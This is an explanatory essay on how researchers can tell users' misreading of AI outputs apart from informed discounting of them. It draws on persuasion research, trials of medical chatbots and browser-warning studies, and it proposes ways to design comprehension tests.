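# Measuring whether AI outputs mislead users: comprehension failure versus informed discounting

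## What it means to misunderstand an AI output, to discount it and to be misled by it

Researchers who study how AI systems affect users often ask whether an output misleads the people who read it. An *output* is whatever the system shows, such as an answer, a forecast, an explanation, a label, a refusal or a stated level of confidence. Its effect depends on how people interpret it and, separately, on how much they believe it. Someone who ignores a warning from an AI system may not have understood it, or may have understood it and decided that the system isn't worth listening to. Clearer wording can correct a misreading, but it does little for a reader who already understands the warning and distrusts the system, and that distrust may not need correcting if it is well founded.

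A chatbot answers a question about a symptom with "this is probably not serious". Ana reads "probably" as "almost certainly" and thinks the chatbot has told her she is fine. Ben understands the sentence, but the chatbot has given him wrong answers before, so he sets this answer aside and rings his doctor. Clara understands the sentence as Ben does and believes it.

To say that Ana has misread the sentence, an experimenter has to compare her reading with a *reference reading*, the correct meaning that the experimenter fixes in advance, with reasons. Here it might be "in about three of four cases like yours there is nothing serious". The reasons matter because "probably" doesn't come with a number, and an experimenter who settled on nine in ten would mark different readers wrong. What a reader thinks the AI said is her *attributed claim*, whether or not she believes it. Ana's is "almost certainly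 nothing serious", and its difference from the reference reading is a *comprehension failure*. What a reader takes to be true after seeing the output is her *own belief*. This needs a separate name because a reader can understand a claim without accepting it, as Ben does when he attributes the right claim to the chatbot but hardly changes his own belief about the symptom.

Ben is *discounting* the output, which means that he has understood it but gives it less than full weight. Suppose he first put the chance that the symptom was harmless at 55%, the chatbot's answer amounts to 75%, and he ends at 60%. He has moved 5 of the 20 points between his first answer and the advice, so his *weight of advice* is 0.25. If Clara moves all the way to the chatbot's answer, her weight of advice is 1. A cruder measure, the *acceptance rate*, is the share of cases in which people's final answers follow the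 output.

A reader must understand an output to discount it. If Ana had distrusted the chatbot, she would have rejected something it never said, so she would still have misunderstood it. A fourth reader, Dan, might take "probably not serious" as a polite way of saying that it could well be serious, and call the doctor too. Someone who sees only the phone calls can't tell Dan's response from Ben's.

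### Being misled

An output has *misled* someone if it has caused them to hold a false belief, or a falser one than before. Suppose that three in four is the right figure. Before reading the output, Ana thought there was a 70% chance that her symptom was harmless, and now she thinks there is a 99% chance. Her error has grown from 5 percentage points to 24, so the output has misled her even though it is true, and even if her symptom turns out to be harmless. Clara believes the correct figure, so the chatbot has not misled her, even if her symptom proves serious.

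The words "because of it" exclude people who already held the false belief and would have kept it anyway. The definition also requires an actual effect on a reader's beliefs, whereas some legal tests of deception require only that a message be likely to mislead.

Comprehension failure and being misled can therefore each occur without the other. The table below is based on the assumptions that belief is yes or no and that a reader who disbelieves a claim keeps the belief she had before.

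| Output | Understood? | Attributed claim believed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Yes | Not misled (Clara) |
| True | Yes | No | Not misled, but may lose good advice (Ben) |
| True | No | Yes | Misled, if the misreading is false (Ana) |
| True | No | No | Not misled |
| False | Yes | Yes | Misled |
| False | Yes | No | Not misled |
| False | No | Yes | Misled, unless the misreading happens to be true |
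| False | No | No | Not misled |

A reader who fails to understand a false output may be no worse off for it. Suppose a chatbot wrongly says that a symptom is not dangerous. A reader who misses the word "not" thinks the symptom is dangerous and sees a doctor in time. A reader who cannot understand the sentence at all does not come to believe it. So a study that counts only comprehension failures, or only false outputs, has not counted the people whom the output misled.

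The table's assumption about disbelief is a simplification. An output may have *residual influence*, an effect on people who understood it and say they do not believe it.

### From seeing an output to acting on it

Between seeing an AI output and acting in response, a person attends to it, understands it, judges its source, and believes it or doesn't. Psychologists have divided this sequence in various ways. *Audience Involvement in Advertising* (Greenwald and Leavitt, 1984) distinguishes four levels at which an audience can engage with a message: preattention, focal attention, comprehension and elaboration. Each level takes up more of a person's limited attention than the one before. The social psychologist William McGuire proposed a longer chain of twelve steps. *Information-Processing Paradigm*, from The Communication Initiative, summarises the chain as starting with exposure and going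 on to attention, interest, comprehension, yielding, memory, decision and behaviour, in that order. A person reaches each step only by going through all the earlier ones.

A user who scrolls past the word "probably" attributes the same claim to the AI as Ana does, but without misinterpreting the word. This is still a comprehension failure, because the definition depends on what the reader thinks the AI said, whatever the cause. A new layout might help this user, but a new wording would not. Actions can also differ from beliefs for reasons unrelated to the AI system. Clara, for example, may believe that her symptom is harmless and still see a doctor because her employer wants a note. A study that records only actions picks up the effects of all such reasons.

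### When discounting is informed

Whether Ben's reaction is a problem depends on what he knows about the chatbot. *Informed discounting* has three conditions:

1. He has understood the output.
2. He holds a roughly accurate *reliability belief*, meaning a belief about how often, or in which cases, the AI is right.
3. He gives the output the weight that this belief implies.

His stated reason, that the chatbot has erred before, does not settle whether he meets the second condition, because every such system errs. That depends on whether he knows roughly how often the chatbot errs, or on which kinds of question. Suppose a chatbot is right about 95% of colds and 50% of rashes, and people ask about colds twice as often, so that it is right 80% of the time overall. A user who knows only the overall figure will trust it too much about rashes and too little about colds. If he also knows the two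 separate figures, he can ignore it about rashes and listen to it about colds, and his low acceptance rate for rashes is then a sign of good judgement.

The third condition needs some arithmetic. Let the chatbot give a flat verdict, "serious" or "not serious", and let it be right with probability r whichever is the case. Let p be Ben's probability, before he reads the verdict, that the symptom is harmless. After "not serious", Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) puts the probability at

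pr / (pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

If Ben starts at 0.70, he should end at about 0.78 if the chatbot is right six times in ten, and at about 0.95 if it is right nine times in ten. If it is right five times in ten, he should ignore it completely and stay at 0.70. Even at nine in ten he should not be certain, so it is right to discount a flat verdict from any fallible system to some degree.

Now suppose Ben ends at 0.78 because he thinks the chatbot is right six times in ten, when it is actually right nine times in ten. This is *misinformed discounting*, which comes from a wrong belief about reliability, and accurate information about the chatbot's record might correct it. Or suppose he knows the chatbot is right nine times in ten and still stays at 0.70. He fails the third condition even though he understands the output and knows how reliable the chatbot is, so neither clearer wording nor a published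 accuracy figure is likely to help him. To apply the word "roughly" in the second condition, an experimenter has to specify beforehand how far off a reliability belief may be and still count as accurate.

### Where the distinction comes from

The separation of understanding from belief comes from research on persuasion, much of it by a group at Yale University in the 1940s and 1950s. *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951) reports an early experiment that measured the two separately. Yale history students read four articles, each ending with the name of its supposed source. For the same text, some students saw a source that most of them trusted and others saw one that most distrusted. An article on the feasibility of atomic submarines, for example, was attributed either to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of the students rated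 trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% did. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterward and four weeks later. In the last two sessions, they also took a sixteen-question quiz on the facts in the articles.

The names made little difference to what the students learned. Straight after reading, they answered 84.0% of the quiz questions correctly for articles with trusted sources and 81.5% for articles with distrusted ones, a gap that chance could easily produce. The names made more difference to the students' opinions. With a trusted source, the share of cases in which students moved towards the article's position was 23.0 percentage points higher than the share in which they moved away, compared with 6.6 points with a distrusted source. Hovland and Weiss described the reaction to distrusted sources as "I know what he is saying, but I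 don't believe it", and also used the word "discount" for it.

The result is good evidence that belief can vary while learning stays about the same, but weaker evidence that credibility has no effect on learning at all. The main analysis rests on 61 students, and the scores are nearly equal only when averaged across topics. On steel, readers of the trusted version answered an average of 3.34 of four questions correctly and readers of the distrusted version 2.73, while on submarines readers of the distrusted version scored slightly higher. Hovland and Weiss also do not report quiz scores from people who had not read the articles, so the students may already have known some of the answers counted in the 84%.

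There was no neutral source either, and the paper concedes that without one nobody can tell whether distrust reduced opinion change or trust increased it. Only the former is discounting in the sense of treating a source as worse than an unknown one. The experiment also could not show whether any discounting was informed, because it measured how far students trusted *Pravda* but not how often *Pravda* was right about submarines.

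Four weeks later, the quiz scores had fallen together, to 64.5% and 66.7%. But agreement with the trusted sources had fallen by 10.7 points and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen by 7.4, so the gap in opinion had disappeared. Hovland and Weiss called this a "sleeper effect" and suggested that people gradually stop connecting what they read with where they read it. If so, how much a reader discounts a source when she first reads it predicts rather little about what she will believe a month later.

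McGuire gave the two processes a simple mathematical form in 1968. The probability that a message influences someone is the probability of reception times the probability of yielding:

P(influence) = P(reception) × P(yielding, given reception).

Reception means attending to a message and comprehending it, and yielding means accepting what one has received. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) count this model among the milestones of persuasion research. Because the model multiplies reception by yielding, very different audiences can produce the same total. A message influences 18% of readers if 90% take it in and 20% of those accept it, or if 30% take it in and 60% of those accept it.

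Because influence is the product of reception and yielding, it also may not steadily rise or fall with a trait that raises reception but lowers yielding. For example, when people read a technical answer from an AI system, those with more expertise might understand it better but be more willing to doubt it. From novices to intermediate users to experts, reception might rise from 0.3 to 0.6 to 0.9 while yielding falls from 0.9 to 0.6 to 0.3. Influence would then be 0.27, 0.36 and 0.27, so the answer would sway intermediate users most.

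The formula does not cover Ana's case. Taken literally, it implies that she did not receive the message, so the message should not have influenced her, yet it moved her belief further than Clara's. The formula allows only for reception to happen or fail, but in a misreading the reader takes in a claim that differs from the reference reading and then yields to that claim.

*Cognitive Learning, Cognitive Response to Persuasion, and Attitude Change* (Greenwald, 1968) found little support for the idea that the people who remember a message best are the ones it persuades, though one might expect this if people can only accept what they have taken in. In one experiment, students read twelve arguments about American foreign aid, six for and six against. One group rehearsed only the arguments for it, another only those against, and a third all twelve. On an immediate test, students in the first two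 groups recalled on average 3.0 of the arguments they had rehearsed and 0.3 of the others. Yet all three groups held about the same views of foreign aid, both immediately and a week later. Each group had fewer than twenty students, so the experiment could have missed a small difference. It could still detect a difference about as large as the one that appeared between groups of similar size who had read only one side.

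In a further study from the same laboratory, 68 students each read an argument either for making Puerto Rico a state or for electing the Secretary of State, and wrote a one-sentence reaction to each of its three main points. With earlier opinions held constant, the students' later opinions correlated at about 0.03 on average with how well they recalled the message, and at about 0.52 with how favourable their written reactions were. Greenwald concluded that what people think in response to a message matters for persuasion and that remembering its content does not.

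This does not make comprehension unimportant, because comprehension is different from retention. A student can understand an argument, reject it and forget it within the hour, and those who wrote reactions to the three points presumably understood them to some degree. The recall score also runs only from 0 to 3, which makes a correlation harder to detect. Even so, the work undermines any inference from one measure to the other. A user may be able to repeat an AI system's answer without believing it, or may keep the opinion it gave her after forgetting the answer itself.

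Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message*, checked comprehension more directly. Students read an interview in which a university administrator argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should change to a trimester system. He came across as either fond or contemptuous of undergraduates, and gave either six arguments or two. All but four students stated his position correctly afterwards, but they were not equally persuaded. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more when they had read six arguments, regardless of how likable he was. Those who expected to discuss something else changed their opinions more when he was likable, regardless of the number of arguments.

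Chaiken's explanation is that people with little at stake use a rule of thumb, such as agreeing with people they like, to accept or reject a conclusion without working through the arguments for it. If this is right, the steps from attention to belief are less tightly linked than McGuire's twelve-step account suggests, because people can judge the source instead of understanding the arguments. Many AI outputs contain an answer and an explanation of it. A user may understand the answer, skip the explanation and believe the answer because the system is usually right. Whether she has understood the output then depends on how much of it the reference reading covers, which the experimenter has to decide before anyone reads the output.

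## Why the rate at which people follow an output cannot show which happened

Suppose an AI system advises 1,000 people to see a doctor and 300 decide to go, an acceptance rate of 30%. Each of the other 700 may have misread the advice, or understood it but discounted it. The 30% rate is compatible with almost any mixture of the two.

Let c be the share of people who understood the output, and a the share of those people whose final answer follows it. Let g be the chance that someone who did not understand the output gives the same answer anyway, by luck or because they already thought so. Then

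acceptance rate = c·a + (1 − c)·g.

With g = 0, this is McGuire's product of reception and yielding. A rate of 30% could then mean that everyone understood the advice and 30% accepted it (c = 1, a = 0.3), that 30% understood it and all of them accepted it (c = 0.3, a = 1), or that 60% understood it and half of those accepted it (c = 0.6, a = 0.5). Clearer wording would not raise the rate in the first case, but could bring it close to 100% in the second.

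Usually g isn't zero, so even more combinations could produce the observed rate. If people choose among five options and those who missed the advice pick at random, g is 0.2, and a 30% rate is possible even if only one person in eight understood the advice, provided they all followed it. If g is 0.3, the same rate is possible even if nobody understood.

Recruiting more people makes the estimate of the rate more precise, but it can't show which combination produced that rate. With 1,000 participants, the 95% confidence interval around 30% runs from about 27% to 33%, and with 100,000 it runs from 29.7% to 30.3%. All the combinations above produce exactly 30%, so they fit either result equally well. Comparing two versions of an output has the same weakness. If a new wording raises acceptance from 30% to 45%, it may have raised c from 0.6 to 0.9, or it may have left c unchanged and raised a from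 0.5 to 0.75, perhaps just by sounding more confident.

A second measurement helps, provided it comes from the same people. Suppose the researcher also asks all 1,000 what the system advised, and 600 answer correctly. If 270 of those 600 followed the advice and 30 of the other 400 did, then c = 0.6, a = 0.45 and g = 0.075. If she instead asks a separate sample and finds that 60% understand, she knows c, but a could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, depending on g. Even when she knows a, it includes people who understood the advice but would have gone to the doctor without it, so she also needs a group that never sees the output.

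### Where a chatbot's correct suggestions go missing

The problem arises in a large trial of chatbots as medical advisers. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what they would do. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know those answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

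Three groups of participants each discussed their scenarios with a different large language model (LLM), either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses per group between August and October 2024. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model alone, and each model's users, named at least one condition from the doctors' lists.

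| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when alone and in about 69% of conversations, while participants named one in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. So about 26 percentage points were lost before a relevant condition came up in conversation, and at least another 34 between the conversation and the final answer. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, yet its users named the fewest relevant conditions. However, the differences between models in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

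The loss before the answer involves neither comprehension nor discounting, because the participant doesn't yet have a correct output to understand or reject. To find the cause, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and the participant mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two of them focused on a single incidental term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in nearly the same way and got opposite advice. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report on the trial, the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, and the one who wrote of a "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a dark room.

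CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* attributes about half of the failures to user error. That is harsh on a patient who leaves out a symptom without knowing that it matters, because in a consultation it is the doctor's job to ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) introduces the term "preformulation gap" for this loss of information and cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 of them, the referral letter and the patient's history were enough for the doctor to reach the diagnosis that was ultimately accepted.

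### Three explanations for the loss after the answer

The larger loss came after the chatbot had named a relevant condition, possibly because participants did not take it in. Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an account from the researchers' side, says that people "did not always notice or remember" the diagnosis when they wrote their final answers. They may also have noticed it but thought the chatbot considered it unlikely, which would be a comprehension failure too.

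Another explanation is distrust. One participant in the 30 conversations apparently held back some symptoms to test the model's suggestions against them later. Bean and colleagues mention aversion to algorithms as a possible cause, and suggest that even occasional errors could lead people to disregard a chatbot's advice. But other participants trusted the model, including one who explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

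Another possibility is that participants understood and trusted the chatbot but could not tell which of its suggestions to choose. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Someone choosing from the chatbot's suggestions at random would have got about 34% right, so participants' own judgement added little. This is consistent with an inability to choose, the explanation the paper leans towards. It is also consistent with participants skimming a long reply and remembering one condition from it, or ignoring the reply and guessing.

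The way the researchers counted suggestions makes the loss harder to interpret. They used GPT-4o to extract the suggestions and told it to return any medical conditions that the response listed. If a chatbot wrote that a haemorrhage was unlikely, "haemorrhage" could therefore count as a suggestion, and a participant who left it out would have understood the chatbot correctly. Researchers can call an omission a failure of comprehension only if they have established the correct reading of each reply, including how likely the chatbot made each condition sound.

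The other detail concerns g. Participants could name a relevant condition that the chatbot had never mentioned, because they recognised the symptoms themselves. People without a chatbot evidently had a good chance of doing so. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means they named one in at most just under half of cases. We therefore can't tell from the totals how often participants kept a relevant suggestion once they had it. They kept one about half of the time if all the relevant final answers came from conversations in which the chatbot had named a relevant condition, but the share could be close to zero if most of those answers came from the other conversations. Bean and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can count how often people dropped a relevant suggestion, but the count would not show why they dropped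 it.

A participant who knew how the chatbots performed would have had good reason to give their suggestions limited weight. People who relied on their own sources identified relevant conditions more often than people with a chatbot, and two in three of the chatbots' suggestions were wrong. Even without a user, the models were right about what to do next in only 56.3% of cases. Their users were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The trial did not measure whether any participant knew these figures or believed anything close to them.

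### The questions that would have decided it

For each scenario, participants had to answer "What healthcare service do you need?" and a second question that asked them to explain their choice and name all the medical conditions they considered relevant to it. Both questions were about what participants themselves believed and decided, not what they thought the chatbot had claimed. Someone who omits gallstones from the list may not know that the chatbot suggested gallstones, or may know it and disagree.

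A few more questions would have separated the three explanations:

- Which conditions did the chatbot suggest, and which did it present as the most likely?
- In how many of ten cases like this one would you expect its leading suggestion to be right?
- Here are its suggestions again. Which of them fits the symptoms best?

A participant who is asked straight after the conversation what the chatbot suggested, and cannot answer, did not take the suggestion in. One who answers correctly but expects the chatbot to be right in only one case out of ten distrusts it, and the researchers could check that expectation against the chatbot's actual record. If a participant knows what the chatbot said, expects it to be right, and still picks the wrong condition with the list in front of her, her difficulty is in choosing. The wording and timing of these questions matter a good deal, because asking what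 the chatbot said can prompt people to reread it.

Bean and colleagues asked participants afterwards how much they trusted LLMs, in general and for medical purposes, and how much they had relied on different sources. These ratings can show that distrustful people followed the advice less, but not whether their distrust was accurate, because a trust rating of, say, four out of seven has no true value to compare it with. An estimate of how often the chatbot is right can be compared with its actual accuracy.

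In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 600 participants in Germany to each read a real patient's description of symptoms and choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Participants then saw a finished piece of advice and chose again. About half saw advice from ChatGPT. The researchers had given ChatGPT the whole description themselves, so that no participant could make the answer worse by leaving something out. The others saw advice from Ada, a symptom-checking app. The ChatGPT group's accuracy barely changed, from 54.8% before the advice to 54.2% after it, while the Ada group's rose from 53.2% to 64.5%.

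In the ChatGPT group, 83% kept their first answer. With only three options, many of them must have already agreed with the advice, so the figure does not establish widespread distrust. Of those who changed, most moved towards more urgent care, and the share of self-care cases that participants judged correctly fell from 16.3% to 8.1%. Kopka and colleagues also report the more informative measure of how often people switched after correct and after incorrect advice, but their count for correct advice from ChatGPT, 38 of 52, does not match the 57% printed beside it.

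Interviews with 24 other people, who used the systems themselves, found both distrust and confusion. Some doubted that a general chatbot had a sound medical basis. One complained that it used technical terms regardless of who was reading. Another had been fairly sure that a case was not urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first, and said afterwards that the answers had confused her. So there is reason to think that both processes operate. But the trial recorded only which level of care people chose, so it cannot show how common distrust and confusion each were among the 299 people who read ChatGPT's advice.

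### Simulated users and newer models

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second LLM to play the user. Bean and colleagues tried this with their own scenarios, telling GPT-4o to act as a patient without medical knowledge, consult one of the three models in plain language, and then answer the same two questions. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the real participants' rates.

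The simulated patients' scores were also a poor guide to which scenarios real people would find hard. For the course of action, a ten-point rise in the simulated score from one scenario to another went with a rise in the real score of about three points for GPT-4o and Llama 3 and two for Command R+, compared with ten if the simulation had tracked the participants perfectly. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. The simulated patients also varied far less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten runs chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Exam questions were no better as a guide, since in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions while its users scored below 20%.

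A simulated user is a particularly bad way to separate comprehension from discounting. The prompt contained no instruction about how carefully the patient should read or how far it should trust a chatbot, so GPT-4o's default behavior stands in for c and a, the quantities the researcher wants to measure.

The three models in the trial are now old, so its percentages may not be current. According to CNA, OpenAI responded that its current models answer health questions much better than its model in the study, which it has since withdrawn. But the models alone already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so more medical knowledge can't close much of the gap. Newer models would have to ask for the missing symptoms, or offer fewer, better suggestions and make clear which one they favour.

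Some evidence suggests that a system built to ask questions can get the information it needs. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, 2026) reports on AMIE, a Google system that took the medical histories of 100 real patients by text chat before their appointments. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its top three included it in 75%. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers checked the list against doctors' records of patients who had already discussed their symptoms with AMIE. The result suggests that the loss of information before the answer can be small. It does not show how much is lost after the answer, because a list can contain the right diagnosis whether or not the patient understands or believes it.

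*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) examines how the format of a test changes newer models' apparent errors in judging urgency, but it involved no human participants. No one seems to have repeated the trial yet with real users and models from 2025 or 2026. The closest study may be a Chinese trial that compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration* lists it as completed in July 2025 with 6,360 participants. According to Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, participants made a first guess without help, so the results could show how much the chatbot changed their guesses, but not why they changed them.

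Another trial, in Lahore, is comparing a structured interface with an ordinary chatbot. The summary in Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public* attributes the earlier failures to incomplete symptom sharing and "poor interpretation of AI advice". The transcripts support the claim about incomplete sharing. Poor interpretation is only one possible explanation for what happened afterwards, and better decisions with the new interface would not be enough to confirm it.

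### Following a warning without understanding it

A high acceptance rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. Browser warnings illustrate this well because, although they are not AI outputs, they are also messages that a user can heed or ignore. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a redesign of the warning that Chrome shows when it can't establish a private connection to a website. The redesign replaced the title "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" and a paragraph of technical explanation with the title "Your connection is not private" and a single sentence about attackers who might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit card details.

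The team also changed the layout. They made the button for leaving the site bright blue and turned the link for continuing to it into plain grey text that appeared only after users clicked "Advanced". To separate the effects of text and layout, Felt and colleagues ran a month-long experiment in 2014 on users of pre-release versions of Chrome. Users heeded 30.9% of warnings with the old text and old layout, and 32.1% with the new text in the old layout. With about 4,000 warnings in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. With both the new text and the new layout, they heeded 58.3%. After Google released the new design to everyone, the rate among ordinary users rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

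To test comprehension, the team collected 7,537 responses to short surveys in which people saw one of five warning texts and answered one question about it. One question asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking their email. The two options were that a hacker might read the email, which is correct, and that the computer might get malware. 37.7% answered correctly with Chrome's old text and 49.2% with the new text, while random guessing would give 50%. Another question asked what information a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on a bank's website. With either text, only 18% chose the correct answer, bank statements, and more than 60% chose "all of the above", which included documents on their own computer. People did better at judging false alarms. On average, they correctly thought that a warning was more likely to mean a hacker was at work on a banking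 site than on a film site.

A layout can raise acceptance by raising g in the formula. Suppose 20% of users understand the warning and 40% of those heed it, both before and after the redesign. If g, the share of the remaining users who heed it, rises from 29% to 63% because the blue button is the obvious one to press, the overall rate rises from 31% to 58%. These figures are invented, but they reproduce the observed rise with no increase in the number of users who understand the warning. Some of the rise may not reflect acceptance. Felt and colleagues acknowledge that some users might have missed the "Advanced" link and thought they had no way to continue, although the researchers found no complaints about this.

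The experiment does not prove that understanding stayed the same. The people who took the surveys were not the people who saw the warnings in Chrome, so we can't tell whether the users who understood were the ones who turned back. The surveys also showed every text in the same neutral layout, so they could not measure what the new layout itself conveyed. The team wanted users to grasp the instruction even without reading, so the redesign may have improved comprehension a great deal if the reference reading is simply "do not go on to this site". But the surveys provide little evidence of improvement if that reading also includes who the attacker is and what he could see.

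The 49.2% doesn't directly measure how many people understood, either. On a two-option question, that score could mean that everyone guessed, or that about half understood the threat and the other half firmly believed it was malware. The 37.7% for the old text is more informative, because guessing alone can't push a score so far below 50%. At least a quarter of those respondents must have had the wrong threat in mind.

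## How to test whether a person understood an output

A comprehension test compares the attributed claim with the reference reading, so the experimenter has to write the reference reading before choosing any questions. Suppose the chatbot gives Ana a slightly longer answer: "This is probably not serious. See a doctor if it gets worse." The reference reading then has four parts:

- Literal content: the symptom is probably harmless, and Ana should see a doctor if it gets worse.
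- Implication: she doesn't need to see a doctor now. Neither sentence states this, but most readers would infer it from the second.
- Confidence: about three in four, with an accepted range of, say, 60% to 90%.
- Source: an automated system that has read a typed description, with no doctor checking its reply.

A participant can understand one part of an output and misunderstand another. She may remember the word "probably" but mistakenly think a nurse wrote the output, so each part that matters needs its own question.

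### Justifying the reference reading

An experimenter can judge a person's interpretation of an output against what the designer meant, what competent readers agree it means, or how the system behaves. The designer's intent works well as a standard for a label or warning that somebody wrote, but less well for a chatbot's reply, because no person wrote it.

Agreement among competent readers is a better basis for establishing both the literal content of an output and its implication. The experimenter shows the output to perhaps twenty suitable people who are not in the study and asks each what it means. *An Empirical Procedure to Evaluate Misinformation Rejection and Deception in Mediated Communication* (Paquin, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2022) describes a small-scale version of this check. Before studying a website for a fictitious weight-loss drug, the researchers held nine pilot interviews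 with people like their intended participants and had an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review the website's claims.

The system's measured behaviour is mainly relevant to statements of confidence. If 75 of every 100 symptoms that the chatbot calls "probably not serious" turn out to be harmless, that supports a reference reading of three in four. If only 50 are harmless, making 50% the reference reading would be a mistake, because every reader who correctly understood "probably" would then fail the test just because the chatbot used the word too freely. The 50% figure belongs in the test of whether the output misled readers, which compares their beliefs with the truth.

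Competent readers sometimes disagree. Twelve of the twenty might take "if it gets worse" to mean any worsening, and eight might take it to mean a marked one. The experimenter can accept both readings or limit the reference reading to what they share, but she shouldn't adopt the majority view and mark the other readers wrong. Paquin and colleagues explain that when an advertisement has several reasonable interpretations and one is likely to mislead, the US Federal Trade Commission holds the seller responsible for that one. By the same reasoning, a split among competent readers is a finding about the output, because the output may mislead even people who read it well.

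### Four kinds of question

| Question | Example | What a right answer shows | What can produce it without understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Which of these sentences did the chatbot write? | The participant noticed the wording | Memory for words, or a lucky guess |
| Paraphrase | What did the chatbot say, in your own words? | She grasped the main point | Repeating phrases, or lenient marking |
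| Inference to a new case | Tom gets the same answer, and his symptom is worse the next day. According to the chatbot, what should he do? | She can work out what follows from the answer | Common sense |
| Application | According to the chatbot, do you need to see a doctor today? | She can apply the answer to herself | A decision she had already made |

Recognition is the easiest to score but gives the weakest evidence of understanding. Ana would recognise "probably not serious" at once and still misread it. A paraphrase is harder to fake, and the FDA prefers questions of this kind in its guidance to drug companies, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010). It recommends only limited use of multiple choice, because people give more reliable evidence of what they understood when they have to produce an answer. Paraphrases are harder to score, though, because the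 experimenter has to decide beforehand how to mark "it said I'm probably fine", which keeps the hedge, and "it said I'm fine", which drops it.

Inference questions work best when common sense can't supply the answer. If a question asks whether Tom should see a doctor when he is getting worse, anyone would say yes, whether or not they had read the output. One of the FDA's examples asks how many teaspoons of a drug Jennifer should give her son, who is 8 years old and weighs 52 pounds. Hardly anyone could answer that without using the label.

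Researchers can also check prior knowledge in a pilot. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested how people read passages written by an LLM. They chose the question of which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science after finding that only about 20% of pilot participants knew or could guess the answer. In the main experiment, some participants read one passage that named the United Kingdom and another that named Germany. For them, the right answer to "What did the AI say?" is that it gave two conflicting answers, so a reference reading has to cover everything the participant saw.

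A good test also asks about something the output doesn't tell the reader. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied explanations of an AI system's predictions about credit applications. A reader might correctly identify which features of an application counted most but wrongly infer that raising a feature with a negative contribution would help. The study therefore tested both whether people understood the information in an explanation and whether they could recognise conclusions it didn't support. For the chatbot's answer, the experimenter could ask how many days Ana should wait before deciding that she is no better. The correct response is that the chatbot didn't say.

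### Asking what the AI said and what is true

These questions separate comprehension from belief only if the participant knows which of the two she is reporting. The standard solution is to ask both "What did the AI say?" and "What do you think is true?" The first question measures what she thinks the AI claimed, and the second measures what she believes herself. Jacoby and Hoyer (1987), who studied how often people misunderstand ordinary television and print, called answers to the first question "communication beliefs". Paquin and colleagues call the two measures claim attribution and claim acceptance.

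For the chatbot's answer, the first question could be: "Which of these is closest to what the chatbot said about the symptom?"

1. It is almost certainly harmless.
2. It is more likely to be harmless than serious.
3. It is more likely to be serious than harmless.
4. There is no way to tell whether it is serious.
5. I don't know what it said.

Option 2 matches the reference reading. Ana, who takes "probably" to mean "almost certainly", would choose option 1. Dan, who hears it as a polite warning, would choose option 3. Option 4 is for readers who take any hedge as an admission of ignorance. An experimenter can collect such misreadings in pilot interviews and base the wrong options on them, so that a wrong answer shows how the participant misread the output. The options should be similar in length and tone, because otherwise a participant who has understood nothing may pick the longest and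 most cautious one.

The second question could be "Whatever the chatbot said, what do you think is true now?" It should not begin "Leaving aside what the chatbot said", because that would invite participants to ignore the advice whose effect the experiment is meant to measure.

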